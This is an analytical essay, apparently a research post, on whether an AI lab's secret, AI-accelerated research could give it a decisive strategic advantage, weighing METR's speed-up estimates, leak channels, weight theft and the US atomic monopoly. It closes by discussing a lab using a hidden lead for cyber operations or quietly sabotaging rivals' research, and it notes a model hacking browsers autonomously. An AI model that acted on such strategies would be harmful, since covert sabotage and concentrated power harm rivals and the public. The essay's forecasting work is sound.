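After correcting his mistake, Kokotajlo still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He thought a single company could probably gain one if it were doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Much less of its progress would come from research done by others than if it did only a tiny share. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past, since leaks would not speed up as much as technology. But he was unsure whether this would make up for leads in time shrinking when everyone accelerates.

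Whether a lead in capability or in months matters more depends on what the leader wants to do. A cyberattack can be over in hours, so its success depends mainly on how much more capable the attacker is that day. Building a fleet of robots takes months even if the designs are perfect, so a laboratory with a six-week lead might lose it before the first factory opened. The leader's directors would also have to notice their advantage, believe in it and agree on what to do. They work at human speed, so Kokotajlo's point about spies applies to them too.

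## How far AI research is speeding itself up

In the simple equation for a lead with leaks, the capability gap widens only if progress accelerates faster than secrets leak. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed measurement of that acceleration, but it covers only one company and much of its evidence is secret.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself and that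 Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so it stops being informative once models pass nearly all of them. METR therefore used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so its timeline could include models that Anthropic never released alongside the public ones.

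METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the speed-up factor ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team still concluded, partly from evidence other than benchmarks, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

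The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate METR report on public models, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

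Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure, but they have to rely on METR's account for most of the rest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

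In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not reached a doubling. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A rival with only the public version could not have known how close to two Anthropic already was.

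### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and the staff had no consensus on AI's share.

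AI's part in AI research has grown. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

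OpenAI uses agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. But people still often have to step in on longer tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. METR found that Anthropic's AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of training that matter most, although the company's researchers saw "signs of life".

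### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what this might mean for research.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. The standard Cobb–Douglas formula in economics raises each input to a power equal to its share and multiplies the results. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, therefore gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

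AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has only about doubled. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as a tool for diagramming how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5.

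When researchers get more done, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa quotes a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that estimates the rate of progress by multiplying labour raised to the 0.55 by computing power raised to the 0.45. By this rule, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done with the same computing power would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

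Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace of progress and estimated a much larger increase in labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training computing has not been growing faster than before, so better software has to supply all of the acceleration. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast. Discovering better software takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

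Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) later estimated that developers who returned for a second study finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimated saving for new recruits was only 4%. The true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that gain the most from AI.

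Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's estimate of ten are hard to reconcile. If labour has risen only 2.5-fold, Cotra's method implies that software is improving about 1.6 times as fast and that overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure covers only coding and dates from the spring, so some of the difference may be real growth since then. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Counting lines of code could miss that benefit. But if Kwa is closer to right about labour, the lower end of METR's range is more likely than the middle.

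### A one-off speed-up or a compounding one

A tool that doubles the speed of research but never improves raises a laboratory's pace only once. Compounding requires the pace to keep rising. At any constant pace, the self-reinforcement rate, *a*, is zero, so any leak shrinks the capability gap.

If Anthropic's pace had instead climbed smoothly to 1.9 times its old level over a year, *a* would be about 0.053 per month, and the gap would widen if secrets had a half-life longer than 13 months. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the half-life would have to be longer than two years for the gap to widen.

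METR's main estimate compares average rates before and after October 2025, so it cannot show whether the pace is still rising. Mowshowitz writes that, on public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and that progress then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, so part of the estimated 1.9-times speed-up could be a one-off gain.

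The code counts suggest that AI's help is still growing. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But that doesn't necessarily mean progress is still accelerating. As Cotra explains, ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

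Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They set the threshold at the point where AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more people or processors.

### Returns to research effort

What happens beyond that point depends on the *returns to research effort*, or r, which measures how much software improves in the long run when research effort rises. If r is 1.4, each doubling of effort eventually brings 1.4 doublings of software quality.

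In a fully automated laboratory, better software also increases the research effort, because the same processors can run more AI researchers, or better ones. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality doubles the effective staff. If r is above 1, each round of improvement then leads to a bigger one, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is below 1, it slows.

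Their formula for the growth rate of software quality, A, is

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discovery becomes as software improves. r is λ divided by β.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The exponent is then 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone.

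| Doublings since full automation | Length of the latest doubling | Total time | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 16 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |

Progress is therefore more than ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Work that took a year at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

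The result depends heavily on r. If r were 0.8 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill's data do not rule this out. Their 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also explain why the central values could be wrong. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress that looks like better software may have needed the extra processors. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. If some of the progress did need more processors, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have a lower r than the historical one.

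Most estimates of r may be too low, because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If one exceptional researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, r should be higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the names on papers, which could bias their result in either direction.

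The formula comes from economies that grow by a few percent a year, and economists have not tested it on anything that doubles in weeks. Eventually, r must also fall below 1, when software gets close to physical limits. The year and a half is best read as what the central estimates imply if nothing else slows progress.

### What could get in the way

Chan and colleagues leave computing power and data out of the calculation. Computing power is the more important omission for a secret lead. Laboratories test new training methods by running experiments, and small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. The limited data suggest that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments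 and training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the limit is much weaker. They can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody has shown how far this works.

Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. For mathematics and coding, developers already rely on data that a model generates itself, by attempting problems and learning from whether it succeeds. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can make a change and test whether it improves the result. It suits biology less, because feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. An automated AI laboratory might therefore get much better at AI research while improving slowly at other things its owner cares about.

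Some research tasks may resist automation. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people still need as long as before for the other 10%, the project finishes only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation can still cause explosive growth if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else. Choosing goals may be one such task at Anthropic, since Claude's judgement about them still has large gaps.

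The last limit is the time it takes to train a model. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a laboratory that makes a year's progress in five weeks could not put all of that progress into a newly trained model every five weeks. But it could keep improving an existing model after its initial training, and more efficient methods would let it reach a given level of capability with a shorter run.

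According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against the strongest versions of these objections, at least in the short term, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, among other parts.

### Who gains from the speed-up

Suppose two laboratories both follow the path in the table, and one reaches full automation three months before the other. When the leader automates, its software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. Seventeen months later it is about 14 times as good, but the rival is still three months behind.

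The speed-up seems to extend beyond Anthropic. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Google and OpenAI both report using AI in almost all of their coding and technical design.

Anthropic may still be speeding up more than the others. If it really moved at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while a rival moved at 1.4 times, it would gain what used to be half a year of progress. The rival would need a little over four months to make that much progress, so the lead would also grow in months. But the figures are weak evidence that Anthropic is pulling away, because METR's 1.4 is not an estimate for any one rival and both of METR's explanations for the difference concern the scores.

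An advantage in chips is a firmer reason to expect a lead to grow, and automation makes it more valuable. While people do the research, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but half the chips falls behind only in experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, it progresses at about 73% of the rival's pace. Once AI does the research, chips also determine how many researchers a laboratory has. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. A laboratory with half as many chips as its rival could run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments, so by the same rule its pace would fall to 50%. Even if it learned each of the leader's methods the day it was discovered, it would have less computing power to find the next one.

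## How quickly AI advances reach rivals

A rival can learn about an advance from a published paper, a product on sale, a new employee or a stolen file. A rival that reads a paper still has to build a model using the method, while one that steals a trained model can use it immediately without knowing how it was trained.

### Papers, products and copied answers

Every competitor can read a paper the day it appears, and a good team can test its idea within weeks. But leading American companies publish far less than they used to. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, and gave competition as one reason. Chinese companies publish more, so a laboratory that hides its own methods can still read about Chinese ones, as in Kokotajlo's hoarding model.

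Chinese companies also release many *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own processors. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, but they don't show how it was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data.

When a company sells access to a model, competitors see what is possible and can use the model for their own research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. A company that sells access to its best model therefore also gives competitors part of the speed-up the model brings to its own research.

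A product also makes *distillation* possible. The rival sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of its own models by training a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the larger one. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead.

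Collecting the answers is cheap. If 800,000 answers averaged 5,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the total would be four billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $25 per million. But a rival that copies a model this way gets the skill without the method behind it, and can copy only a model that its owner lets outsiders use.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI launched o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for succeeding. It kept the details of the training secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

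Sixty-nine days after OpenAI launched o1, DeepSeek previewed a similar model. It released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's launch, along with the model's weights and a paper on the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1 130 days behind, counting from when a proprietary model first reached R1's score.

The central idea behind DeepSeek's R1 was simple. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct answers, which a program can check in mathematics and coding. In a version that used only this method, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its existing base model into R1 at about $294,000.

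OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denied training R1 on o1's reasoning but acknowledged that web pages in its training data included some text written by OpenAI's models. In the week R1 was released, Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a reasoning model trained in much the same way. The two companies' similar timing suggests that o1's launch and earlier published research mattered more than any one leak, although both companies could also have learned from OpenAI's outputs.

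The 130 days are counted from OpenAI's public announcement of o1. In November 2023, Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI project named Q\*, which it later linked to the work that became o1. If OpenAI already had the main idea then, DeepSeek took about 14 months to match it. For the first ten of those months, outsiders had only rumours, and nobody released a comparable model. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after its launch. The Soviet bomb programme similarly expanded after Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work.

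### Staff moves, stolen methods and rediscovery

Researchers who change jobs take with them the methods they used and their knowledge of failed experiments, which papers rarely mention. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly made some departing staff wait up to a year before joining a competitor, and many of the methods they knew might have been out of date by then.

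Methods can also leak through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing clusters to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. Other thefts have probably stayed secret, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often methods leak.

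Independent rediscovery needs no leak. The rival has to do its own experiments, and the leader may not even notice.

### The lag of open-weight models

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these channels by comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones. For each open-weight release, Raschka finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on an index of many tests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives release dates for several of the models.

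| Open-weight model | Company | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model.

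The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That is a lag of about five months.

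Whether the lag has narrowed depends on the measure. Raschka's figures show no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 lagged by about as much in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro does now. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It says the lag has stayed roughly the same since then.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger trend. It divides language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. In each era, one company jumps ahead and others work out how it did so. Open models have matched the closed model that started each era in about half the time it took in the era before. But three eras is a small sample, and better closed models soon surpass the one that started the era. Open models could therefore match that first model faster every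 time and still trail the current leader by as much as before.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2.8. At present, though, Mozilla finds that open models are improving faster on this measure, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

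### Why public models can't reveal a hidden lead

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Suppose the leader keeps a new model private for *h* months before releasing it, and the rival keeps its own private for *k* months. Then

true lead = public lag + *h* − *k*

If the public lag is three months, the leader waits four months and the rival waits one, the true lead is six months.

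The public lag can shrink while the true lead stays the same. If the leader starts holding its models back for four months instead of one, its rivals' public models will seem to have gained three months on it. A shrinking public lag might therefore mean that rivals are catching up, or that the leader has become more secretive. Models that the leader never releases don't affect the public lag at all.

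The same problem affects comparisons between the leading closed laboratories, which are closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about seven weeks earlier. Google had not been so close to the lead since February. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The order can change with each release, and release dates depend partly on how long each company chooses to wait.

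### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The best evidence on how long a company waits to release a model is METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which dates the internal ones by when most employees could use them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to calculate the gap between the best internal model and the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn a public model.

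How much time a 5-point lead represents depends on how fast scores rise. Mozilla reports that the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's original index is 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, 5 points takes two and a half months. But Claude's scores have recently risen faster. Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher than Fable 5.1 after ten weeks at most, and at that pace 5 points takes about six weeks. So Anthropic's staff were probably working with models six to eleven weeks ahead of anything the public could use. This estimate is rough because a point on Anthropic's version of the index may not equal a point on the original. A few researchers may also have had each model before most employees did, which would make the gap longer.

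Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro nine weeks after Anthropic released the model that Kimi matched. Adding six to eleven weeks for the time Anthropic kept its model private gives it a true lead of about four months, minus however long Moonshot kept its own model private.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that it had made the team productive enough to move some plans forward by six months. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was six months ahead, because the remark is about product plans and Sottiaux had an interest in praising a new product. But Liberty notes that days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited a model "significantly more capable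 than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI therefore already had a better model when competitors got access to Astra.

The gap between AI companies' internal and public models may widen. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely, and some want to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and give no scores, so the report is better evidence of the debate over release than of the size of the gap.

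Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects longer delays before models are released, even if companies don't decide to withhold them. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards, agree on secure arrangements with cloud providers, deal with legal questions and train the model for tasks customers want, such as making slides. A model used internally as an AI researcher needs little of this. As research speeds up, the company loses more progress for each week it spends preparing a release. The need for revenue still gives companies a reason to release sooner.

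### Whether leaks stay at human speed

Kokotajlo expected research to run 10 to 100 times faster and leaks to speed up much less. That seems right for leaks through staff who change jobs. If research runs ten times faster, someone who resigns and starts a new job three months later would arrive having missed what used to be 30 months of research. An insider who copies files for a year would also have trouble keeping up.

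Other channels don't have the same limit. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and a rival can begin the day a product goes on sale. Rediscovery depends on the speed of the rival's own research, so it is faster if the rival also has automated researchers.

Hacking is also getting faster. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Breaking into a browser is much easier than stealing a model from a well-defended laboratory, and defenders have AI too. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a spy service no longer needs a skilled person for every step of an attack.

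### Stolen weights

Theft of model weights is the most serious problem for Kokotajlo's claim, because a human spy who succeeds even once gets the finished model.

A model's weights can be copied quickly. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under two and a half hours. If a laboratory limited the data leaving its network to 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take 110 days, giving staff more time to notice. Weights have little protection once many people have a copy. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

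In Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American company's model, in February 2027. The Chinese project gets in one night what it might have taken many months to build. But the American company has a better model, Agent-3, the next month, and later that year it is about two months ahead. The scenario is fiction, but it illustrates how a company could lose its lead to a theft and then regain it.

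In the simple equation for a lead with leaks, *d* stands for a steady leak. Stolen weights instead reduce the capability gap to almost nothing at once, and the gap then starts to grow again unless the thief steals the next model. A thief who copied the latest model every six months and did no research would be between zero and six months behind, or three months on average, however fast the leader's research was going.

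A thief would still need processors. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If both sides have automated their research and the thief has a seventh of the leader's chips, then by Greenblatt's rule the thief's research moves at a seventh of the leader's pace. One month after the theft, the thief would need another six months to reach the point the leader had reached by then.

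This is a good reply if the thief wants to win a long research race, but a weaker one if the thief wants to use the model for something that needs few copies, such as a cyberattack. National shares of chips are also a poor guide to how many chips any two projects have, since many companies divide the American chips and China's government could concentrate its own. The leader's closest American competitors have enough chips to make full use of stolen weights, but they have the most to lose in court if caught.

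Protecting the weights can also slow a developer down. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. If its rivals kept working, each month of delay shortened its lead by a month.

### What secrecy can stop

A laboratory that keeps a model entirely to itself blocks the fastest ways for its advances to reach rivals. Rivals cannot read a paper about the model, learn from its launch that such a model is possible, rent it or distil its answers. Hiding the evidence can still be difficult. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

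Rivals could still obtain a secret advance by hiring staff who know about it, stealing it or rediscovering it, though a laboratory can limit leaks by telling fewer people about each method. Rivals also have more reason to steal a model they cannot get legally. The lag of about three months for publicly released models probably underestimates how long a lead from a withheld advance would last, because it comes from a market in which rivals can study, rent and copy what the leader sells.

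Most laboratories will probably sell one model while using a better one internally. Distillation then helps rivals approach the capability of the model on sale, but they would have to do their own research or steal the laboratory's work to get further.

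## How long secrecy must last to matter

How long a laboratory would have to hide its best model to gain anything important depends on how much the model speeds up its research and how long it takes to turn that research into something that affects others.

### Months hidden and months gained

Suppose the leader's research runs at *m* times the old pace while the rival's stays at the old pace. In *t* months of secrecy, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in *mt* months at the old pace, while the rival makes *t* months' worth, so the leader's lead grows by (*m* − 1)*t* months. The leader would have to keep its secret for 49 / (*m* − 1) months to gain 49 months, the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

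| Leader's speed-up factor | Secrecy needed to gain 12 months | To gain 37 months (two-stage hydrogen bomb) | To gain 49 months (atomic bomb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30 months | 93 months | 123 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 37 months | 49 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 6 weeks | 4 months | 5.4 months |

At a speedup of two, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, each month of secrecy adds one month of progress to a laboratory's lead. To gain a lead like the American one, a laboratory would have to hide its work for four years, about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

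A lead is harder to build when the rival is also speeding up. If the rival works at *n* times the old pace, the leader gains only (*m* − *n*)*t* months of old-pace progress. The rival can also make that progress *n* times as fast, so its delay in actual months is (*m* − *n*)*t* / *n*.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Secrecy needed to gain 49 months of old-pace progress | Secrecy needed to put the rival 49 actual months behind |
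|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 82 months | 114 months |
| 4 | 2 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 10 | 5 | 10 months | 49 months |
| 10 | 8 | 25 months | 196 months |

The last column depends only on the ratio between the two paces. A leader that works twice as fast as its rival needs 49 months to get 49 months ahead, whether the paces are 2 and 1 or 10 and 5.

Both tables also assume that the rival never reaches the leader's pace. If the rival automates its research four months after the leader and speeds up by the same factor *m*, the leader's gain stops growing at 4(*m* − 1) months of progress at the old pace. That is four months if *m* is two and 36 months if *m* is ten. Hiding a model therefore helps only as long as it delays the rival's own automation.

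A real speed-up would also build gradually. On Chan and colleagues' central path for a fully automated laboratory, a leader that kept its secret for a year would gain less than five months on a rival still working at the old pace. After 17 months it would have gained about 23 months, and six weeks later more than 49. Almost all the benefit comes at the end, so the leader would lose most of it if the secret leaked in the sixteenth month. The end is also the least certain part of the path, because long training runs and a shortage of processors would probably slow progress there first.

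The power a country gains from 49 months of progress depends on which capabilities that progress brings. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and until then only the United States had the weapon. If AI capability doubles every six months, 49 months of progress make the leader nearly 300 times as capable by whatever measure is doubling, but that could mean a way into any computer network or merely a much cheaper chatbot. Three months of progress matter a great deal if they include the point at which a model can disable a rival's defences, but even three years may matter little if both sides passed that point long ago.

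### The atomic monopoly

A lead doesn't change anyone else's position until its holder turns it into weapons, products, production or influence. The United States held its atomic monopoly for four years but gained surprisingly little from it.

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the stockpile held two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Until the end of 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry them, all in one bomber group in New Mexico. These were propeller-driven B-29s, which needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities, and jet fighters were beginning to make them obsolete.

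In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed the current American war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that even if every bomb reached its target, Soviet industrial capacity would fall by only 30 to 40%, and that this alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States was producing bombs in quantity only as its monopoly ended. Its stockpile grew to nearly 300 by mid-1950, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

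Politics also limited the use of the monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others wanted the United States to threaten war while it alone had the bomb, to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. The American government never made that threat. President Truman kept the bombs with a civilian commission and in July 1948 refused to hand them to the armed forces, although the Soviet Union had just cut the land routes to West Berlin. He sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year.

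Fear of the bomb may be one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes. But the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from starting the blockade, or from backing a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia that February.

An AI laboratory would avoid the production delay, at least for anything a model can do by itself. The United States had to make plutonium for every bomb, whereas a laboratory can copy a trained model onto all its processors within hours. The laboratory would still face political obstacles, since it would probably have to persuade a government and its own staff before using its advantage against anyone.

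### Which uses come quickest

Of the ways a company could use a secret lead, further AI research produces results soonest. But that research only enlarges the lead, and nobody outside the company is worse off until the company uses the lead for something else.

Cyber operations come next, since an attack needs no factory. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also expect attack and defence to keep pace in digital fields, since AI speeds up both. That is less reassuring when the lead is secret, because the defenders don't have the attacker's model and may not know they need it. But a large attack would reveal the capability, much as Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb, and the victims would start fixing the vulnerabilities. The leader might do better to break in quietly and copy or sabotage its rivals'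 research, which would lengthen the lead without revealing it.

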